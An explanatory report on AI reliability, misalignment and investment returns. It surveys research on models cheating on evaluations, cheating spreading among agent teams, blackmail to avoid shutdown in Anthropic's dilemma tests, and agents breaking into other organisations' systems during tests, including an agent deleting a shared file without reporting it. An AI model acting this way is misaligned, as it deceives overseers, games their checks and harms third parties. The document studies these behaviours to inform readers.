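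In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared reasoning and truthfulness scores for 63 models that had only been pretrained. In most model families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among the smaller models but rose with reasoning among the larger ones. The trend reversed at sizes from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters, depending on the family, and two families trained on carefully selected data showed no decline. The study relies mainly on two benchmarks, and the turning point is uncertain. For Pythia, the family with the most data, it could lie anywhere from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, a range that extends beyond the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as size.

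### How often current models cheat

Developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't fit such laws to them, but they can measure how often the models cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

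| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the large differences are real, and they are evidence against the prediction that more capable models cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, are among the models that cheat least.

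How often models cheat also depends heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every attempt audited. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

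The same experiment tested whether models would stop cheating when told to. Without an instruction, they cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts. With a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure, the rate dropped to 8.5 per cent. Most models therefore understood the instruction and followed it, as the first mechanism predicts. But eight still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to.

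The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its own tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives figures for five models that each made 475 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 11.4 and 12.6 per cent, so these OpenAI models showed no clear trend as they improved.

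These rates include only the cheating that someone caught. The models in AISI's study didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If so, a falling rate could partly reflect cheats that testers missed, and nobody can yet say how much of the fall they explain.

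Users' complaints also underrepresent failures that are hard to notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier put 1,566 of them under "overeagerness", such as doing more than the user asked, and only 217 under reward hacking. The reports are unverified and can't show how often agents misbehave. Users are also much more likely to notice a missing folder than a rigged test, so the low count is only weak evidence that reward hacking is rare.

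### Cheating can spread between agents

Companies now scale up by running many agents together, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tests of a single agent may not predict how such a group behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

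OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents running the same model shared a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then tested which part of the record led agents to cheat. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating by single agents from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, even with no example to copy. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, but they also learned the method from the cheats they saw. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Catching the first offender therefore didn't stop the others, but warnings from honest agents helped. In one experiment,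 a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the planted cheat first appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11 to 30 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent.

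It is less clear how far the habit carries over to other work. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, and in the networks none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A company could therefore limit the carry-over by restarting its agents between jobs. Agents also couldn't solve any of the study's problems honestly, so the rates of cheating would be much lower in ordinary work.

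The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of developers may depend on the test or the exact model version, so a buyer shouldn't infer much from either result alone.

### Consistent errors or erratic ones?

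If a model's failures all serve the same wrong goal, more capability makes them more dangerous. If the failures are erratic, they are more like industrial accidents, which can be very costly but don't add up to a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind dominates. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

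error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was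 less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they got better at learning the right goal faster than they got better at pursuing it consistently.

On the programming tasks, incoherence can get worse as a model improves, a flaw it shares with Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score. If a model's code passes a single test with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is p. This flaw can't explain all of the results, because when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts by the same model at the same tasks, the average scores were similar but the errors in the longer attempts were more erratic.

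Erratic errors are easier to fix than systematic ones. Averaging several answers to each question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 tested, but left the bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't help with actions that an agent can't undo.

The study is reassuring about models that acquire a wrong goal by accident and pursue it relentlessly. It provides much less evidence about cheating, because its tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias: a model can depart from the objective its developers trained it on, or that objective can depart from what the developers wanted. They believe the second source hardly affected their tasks. They worry that where it is present, it would come to dominate as greater capability removes the other errors. Vaid's agents were certainly not erratic, since 94 per cent of them did the same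 forbidden thing after seeing it accepted.

### What alignment training achieves

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96 per cent of runs. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

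Opus 4 was more prone to such behaviour than Sonnet 4, the smaller model released with it, so size didn't produce this change. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the examples that taught Claude 4 to behave well were ordinary chats, while the tests had the model use tools. The researchers gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

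| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30m tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30m tokens | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85m tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas | 3m tokens | about 1% |

The first kind of training did little, even though every example showed an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the test would tempt it to do. The last kind did best for its size, even though the AI in those examples only gave advice and never faced a temptation itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it good behaviour alone. In another experiment, training on stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution,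 which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

In these experiments, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples. A developer can therefore reduce misbehaviour to zero on a well-known test without making the model much safer, and the test may then be less useful for detecting problems.

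Another group at Anthropic is less optimistic. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the obvious method generalised poorly before they found a better one. Kutasov and colleagues also worked with older models and used audits that their own company had designed. It seems that alignment training can achieve a lot, but that developers can't yet predict how widely a model will apply a particular lesson.

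None of this training needed much compute. Three million tokens is less than 1/400,000 of the text DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The work mainly took researchers' time, because they had to try many versions of the data and small details mattered. When they left out the final step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent back to 19 per cent.

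### How much depends on the developer

Models of similar ability behave differently, which suggests that size does not largely determine alignment. 茄子 reports AISI's view that cheating depends largely on how a company trains its models, including the alignment training, and not only on the models' ability.

Changes between models from the same company support this. Anthropic's rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent for the Gemini 4 models. Size may explain some of that drop, since Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster models. OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July while trying to cheat an evaluation, but by December the company had the four lowest rates. However, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a new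 model after it fell short in alignment tests.

The companies also do well on different things. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat at least ten times as often. But Astra is far more likely than Gemini 4 Argon to guess when it doesn't know a fact. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were also among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent. One would expect this if companies mostly improve the behaviours they work on, whereas a general improvement from scale should have helped with all three.

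The low scores warrant some caution. After the events of July, OpenAI had a strong incentive to train its models not to cheat in tests, and such training can improve a model's scores more than its behavior, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but they can train on similar ones. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

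The effects of scale are also hard to separate from those of money and effort, because the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most alignment research. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Their developers may have had smaller models, smaller safety teams or both. Separating the two influences would require giving the same alignment training to models of very different sizes. Canale did this for models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only the leading companies could repeat it with the models that investors are paying for.

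## What do unreliability and misalignment cost the investor?

Customers bear the cost of an AI system's mistakes, so they will pay less for a system that makes more of them. Suppose an insurer uses a model to process claims. A correct result is worth $100, and an error that nobody notices costs $2,000. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks its work, the average claim is worth

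0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $2,000 = −$5

and the insurer would do better without the model. At 99 per cent accuracy, the same sum gives $79.

The insurer could instead pay a clerk $30 to check each claim. If the clerk catches every error and a caught error earns nothing, each claim is worth $65 at 95 per cent accuracy and $69 at 99 per cent. Checking therefore turns a loss into a profit at 95 per cent accuracy, but lowers the profit by $10 a claim at 99 per cent.

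| Accuracy | Value per claim, unchecked | Value per claim, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$320 | $50 |
| 95% | −$5 | $65 |
| 98.5% | $68.50 | $68.50 |
| 99% | $79 | $69 |
| 99.5% | $89.50 | $69.50 |

At 98.5 per cent accuracy, the expected loss from errors equals the cost of the check. Another percentage point of accuracy is worth only $1 per claim below that level, because the clerk would have caught the extra errors anyway, and $21 above it. Going from 80 to 95 per cent therefore adds $15 per claim, less than the $21 added by going from 98.5 to 99.5 per cent, even though it would look like a much bigger advance on a benchmark. A more capable model can still earn more by taking on new kinds of work, even if someone has to check all of it.

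A model is also more valuable if it can flag the claims it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the 95 per cent model marks one claim in ten as doubtful, and four fifths of its errors are among those. If the clerk checks only the marked claims, checking costs an average of $3 per claim, and one claim in a hundred still has an unnoticed error. The average claim is then worth $95 − $3 − $20 = $72, which is $7 more than if the clerk checks every claim. If the clerk still checked every claim, raising the model's accuracy to 99 per cent would add only $4.

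A developer whose model improved from 95 to 99 per cent accuracy could charge the insurer up to $14 more per claim, at least until a competitor caught up. But the insurer first has to establish that the model is good enough to leave unchecked. About 200 claims in a row without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1.5 per cent, but a model that is 99 per cent accurate has only a 13 per cent chance of processing 200 claims without an error. The insurer may therefore need a trial of thousands of claims before it can safely stop checking, and until then it will pay for the model as if it were less reliable.

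### Do businesses profit from using AI?

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the MIT study that Marcus cited in 2025, is probably the best-known evidence that organisations are not getting a return from generative AI. It claimed that 95 per cent were getting none, based on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences, and more than 300 publicly announced projects.

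The study's figures don't support the often-repeated version of its claim, that "95 per cent of pilots fail". For AI tools built for a particular task, 60 per cent of organisations had looked into them, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into successful use, so about a quarter of those that ran pilots succeeded. For general tools such as ChatGPT, nearly 40 per cent reported deployment. The researchers judged success largely from what people told them, not from company accounts, and people at conferences aren't a representative sample of businesses. NANDA, the MIT project behind the study, develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the study presents as part of the solution. The study is reasonable evidence that custom projects often stall, but it provides little evidence of how much money companies make or lose.

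Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which nearly two thirds of respondents said their organisations had not begun to scale AI across the business. Only about one company in 18 had integrated AI deeply and credited it with more than 5 per cent of earnings.

Controlled trials are better evidence of whether AI saves time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 programmers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether AI could be used for each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of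 the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading and correcting code that they then threw away.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new ones, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial is therefore poor evidence against current models, but it remains good evidence that people can't judge their own time savings, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them deserve less trust.

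Studies of whole companies in early 2026 found small effects or none. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. In the accounting firm PwC's January 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56 per cent reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12 per cent reported both. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 12,000 European firms, estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing employment. Executives could easily miss a gain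 of that size amid three years of other changes.

These studies predate the strongest models of 2026, but little had apparently changed by October. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports the view of the chief economist at the asset manager Apollo that AI had produced no financial return for American companies outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth.

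Customers keep buying more despite the lack of returns. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's reported net revenue retention as about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each paid it more than $10 million in the past twelve months. But many of the biggest buyers are in the industry that Apollo's economist excluded. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and through a few distribution channels.

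The cost of checking may explain much of this pattern. Where good tests exist, programmers can check a model's code automatically for very little. If the insurer's check cost $1 instead of $30, a model with 95 per cent accuracy would be worth $94 per claim with the check, more than a 99 per cent model without one. AI will therefore probably pay first in software, and later in work where a person has to read everything. Investors' returns depend on how much of the remaining work becomes cheap to check, or reliable enough not to need checking, before the hardware wears out.

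### Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest results

The two leading developers had very different third quarters. Anthropic's figures come from Rijo and from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |
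| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57bn | $10.9bn, before $2.6bn of stock pay |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09, before stock pay |

Anthropic's operating loss is a better measure of its business than the net loss in some headlines. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. The operating loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones.

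Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million. If customers had used just as much without the cuts, revenue would have risen by roughly $6 billion, so lower prices reduced the growth by about a tenth.

OpenAI is further from making a profit. Before stock pay, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. With stock pay included, it spent $2.35. Its business with companies also doubled. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A forecast based on the earlier figure would have started about 40 per cent too high.

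Both companies sell models that guess when they don't know the answer, so a developer can evidently grow fast and nearly break even despite that fault. Neither company's accounts show how much more customers would pay if they could trust the models.

### What the hardware has to earn

The cloud companies in TrendForce's forecast will spend about $957 billion on capital investment in 2026. Suppose they have to recover it evenly over five years and earn 10 per cent a year on the money still tied up. The average balance is half of the outlay, so the amount needed each year is

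$957bn / 5 + 0.10 × $957bn / 2 = $191bn + $48bn = $239bn

This is only the cost of the hardware and buildings, before electricity, wages, research and taxes. The result depends heavily on how long the assets keep earning.

| Useful life | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $367bn |
| 5 years | $239bn |
| 6 years | $207bn |
| 10 years | $144bn |

It is more realistic to assume a mixture of lifespans, since buildings outlast chips. If 65 per cent of the money goes on equipment that lasts five years and 35 per cent on buildings that last twenty, the companies need about $189 billion a year at first, though payments for the buildings continue long after the equipment is gone.

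Storm argues that chips and servers may become obsolete within two or three years, because Nvidia releases a better generation every year. So far that looks too pessimistic, since CoreWeave could still raise the rent on its Ampere chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. But the prediction would be much more plausible if the market had spare capacity.

Falling prices make early revenue more important. If income from the same outlay on hardware falls by 30 per cent a year, it has to be about $430 billion in the first year to recover the same total over five years, because it will be only about $100 billion in the fifth. The price of AI work has been falling much faster than this, but a chip's income needn't fall as fast if better software lets it do more work and customers want the extra work.

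Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That is less than half of the $239 billion, and they also have to pay staff and other costs from that revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud companies, which have other customers and use many of their chips for search, advertising and their own AI products. But the $239 billion covers only one year's investments. If the companies spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, as TrendForce expects, the same calculation adds $375 billion a year, for a total of $614 billion a year.

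Two more quarters of growth at the recent pace would take the two developers' combined revenue to about $236 billion a year, so a defender of the investment can look at the same figures and see no cause for alarm. A slowdown would therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic's quarterly growth has already dropped from 144 to 47 per cent.

### Can any developer keep its profits?

Revenue growth alone won't repay investors if competition pushes prices down to cost. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), written on 13 November, Gary Marcus repeats an argument he first made in 2023, that developers use similar techniques and training data, so none has a technical advantage that others can't soon copy. He expects this to lead to price wars that make it hard to earn a profit. He adds that training and inference are expensive, citing a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10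 billion to develop. He also thinks that even if reliability is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the money. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, he took the fall in technology shares as a sign that the bubble had burst.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shares the concern about prices. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as predicting a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies charge more. LeCun has a financial interest in this because his company is developing a rival approach.

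Defenders mostly accept that any particular model will lose its value quickly. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a blog post, agrees with critics that models are commodities whose prices collapse, but argues that investors should ask who stays ahead, since a company that keeps releasing the best model can keep charging for it. Growing demand has also quickly made the cost of a model smaller relative to revenue. Spread over six months, the $10 billion for Claude 5.5 comes to $5 billion a quarter, which is more than three times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 but under a third of its revenue a year later. Companies generally count research costs as an expense straight away, so Anthropic's near break-even result already includes most of what it spent on developing models that quarter.

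A company that loses its lead may still keep customers who find it hard to switch. In a note on Anthropic from the second quarter of 2026, the research firm PitchBook estimated that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. Its example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it credited with 54 per cent of the enterprise coding market. Customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. PitchBook also saw a danger in Anthropic depending so much on coding.

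Demand growth is a good answer to the claim that nobody wants to pay for these models, but a weaker one to Marcus's point about competition. Chips were scarce in 2026, and companies that are short of capacity have little reason to cut prices. The price war that Marcus expects could still come when the data centres now under construction open and companies cut prices to fill them, so Anthropic's $600 million of reductions may be a poor guide to it.

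Reliability could become a lasting advantage for a developer. Similarly capable models from different developers differ widely in how often they guess or cheat, and a customer that has spent months confirming that one model is safe to leave unchecked would have to repeat the trial before switching to another. That would discourage switching among the customers who gain most from reliability. There is little evidence for this so far, partly because developers update their models so often that a customer may have to repeat its tests even if it stays with the same developer.

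### When a model misbehaves

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after poor alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

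OpenAI hasn't said what the decision cost, but PitchBook's half-life allows a rough guess. If a model's commercial lead halves every six months, releasing it a month late loses about 11 per cent of the lead's total value. With a half-life of a year, the loss is about 6 per cent. The company also has to pay for the training run, the staff and the idle capacity in the meantime. But releasing a deceptive agent could have cost more, and GPT-6.2 Astra later recorded the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Investors can reasonably see the delay as part of the cost of a more saleable product, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how the shelved model would have done with customers.

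The break-in at Hugging Face in July was more serious because it harmed another company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Because this happened during OpenAI's own testing, it shows that a company can face the consequences of misalignment before any customer uses its agents.

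On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court has yet to decide whether that is right. The case matters to investors in every AI company because, in the insurance example, the insurer bears the $2,000 loss unless a contract or a court shifts it to the developer. If developers had to pay even a tenth of such losses, a model with 99 per cent accuracy would cost its developer an average of $2 per unchecked claim, which could be more than the developer charges. A month before the lawsuit, Marcus suggested in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* that LLMs might one day become known for the liability they create.

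Anthropic told investors about similar dangers before they bought its shares. Its prospectus devotes more than 90 pages to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a long list doesn't show how likely any item is. But some of the disclosures describe past events. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

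The prospectus also describes how misalignment could damage the company from inside. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that misaligned behaviour could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or into the training of future models. Anthropic also says its ability to measure alignment "may decline" because models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. If it does, investors will have less information about this risk as it grows.

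Anthropic warns that an incident at any leading AI company might bring a public backlash and new regulation, which could hurt all developers. A fall in demand would strain Anthropic's finances. Mills notes that customers can reduce their use fairly quickly, while Anthropic's minimum payments for computing stay fixed, and that missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. At third-quarter levels, losing 10 per cent of revenue without saving any costs would have increased the operating loss from about $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion. The company could survive that for a long time, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before it sold shares to the public.

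Anthropic's shareholders have also accepted limits on how far the company will put their profits first. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. A board chosen this way could hold back a profitable model on safety grounds, and shareholders would have known this when they bought their shares.

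Share prices are a poor measure of the cost of the largest accidents. The prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that destroys the company costs them about $13 billion a year on average, whether the accident does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion, and everyone else bears the rest. An investor has even less reason to consider the risk of human extinction, which the prospectus also mentions, because it would make every other investment worthless too.

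## What are the alternatives, and what have they shown?

Critics who think the money should go elsewhere usually propose one of four research programmes, each based on a different view of what is wrong with LLMs. Supporters of world models think text can't teach a machine how the physical world works. Neurosymbolic researchers think neural networks need explicit logic to reason dependably. A third group wants systems that keep learning from their own experience, and a fourth wants engineers to be able to calculate or prove a system's safety.

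### World models

Yann LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful but says they will never reach human-level intelligence. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) quotes him complaining that they are "limited to the discrete world of text" and "can't predict the consequences of their actions". In July, he told a conference in Paris that a small child gets more knowledge from looking at the world than the largest chatbot does from reading the internet (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

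LeCun has often supported this by comparing the data a child sees with the text used to train an LLM. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the training text of a large LLM. But what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn from them.

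One way to build a world model is to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. But nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries will waste much of its capacity. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, works differently:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its representation.
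2. A second network, the predictor, takes the current representation and an action, and estimates the next representation.
3. Training adjusts the networks so that the estimate gets closer to the representation of what really happened.

The encoder can leave out the leaves because it doesn't have to reproduce them. But it could also give every observation the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so training has to prevent this "collapse". *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a stable way to do this with little compute, by pushing the representations towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread so that different scenes get different numbers.

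Meta tested a JEPA on real robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder with a billion parameters that learned from internet video by predicting the representations of missing parts. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's movements. They gave the system a task by showing it a picture of the desired result. It sampled hundreds of possible movements, predicted the result of each, and chose the one whose predicted representation was closest to that of the picture. After each movement, it planned again from a new camera image.

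The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations. Each figure covers 20 trials, split between two laboratories that neither model had seen in this training.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

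With so few trials, V-JEPA 2's score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true success rate from 56 to 94 per cent, but its lead over Octo is too large to be luck. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement. Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, took four minutes and failed every pick-and-place trial.

However, the robots had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Planning without such help is hard because prediction errors build up over long sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

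In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) improved planning by training one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner spends less time on bad options. They report that success rates rose from 28.6 per cent with earlier JEPAs to 89.7 per cent on tasks involving contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent when the goal was 100 steps away.

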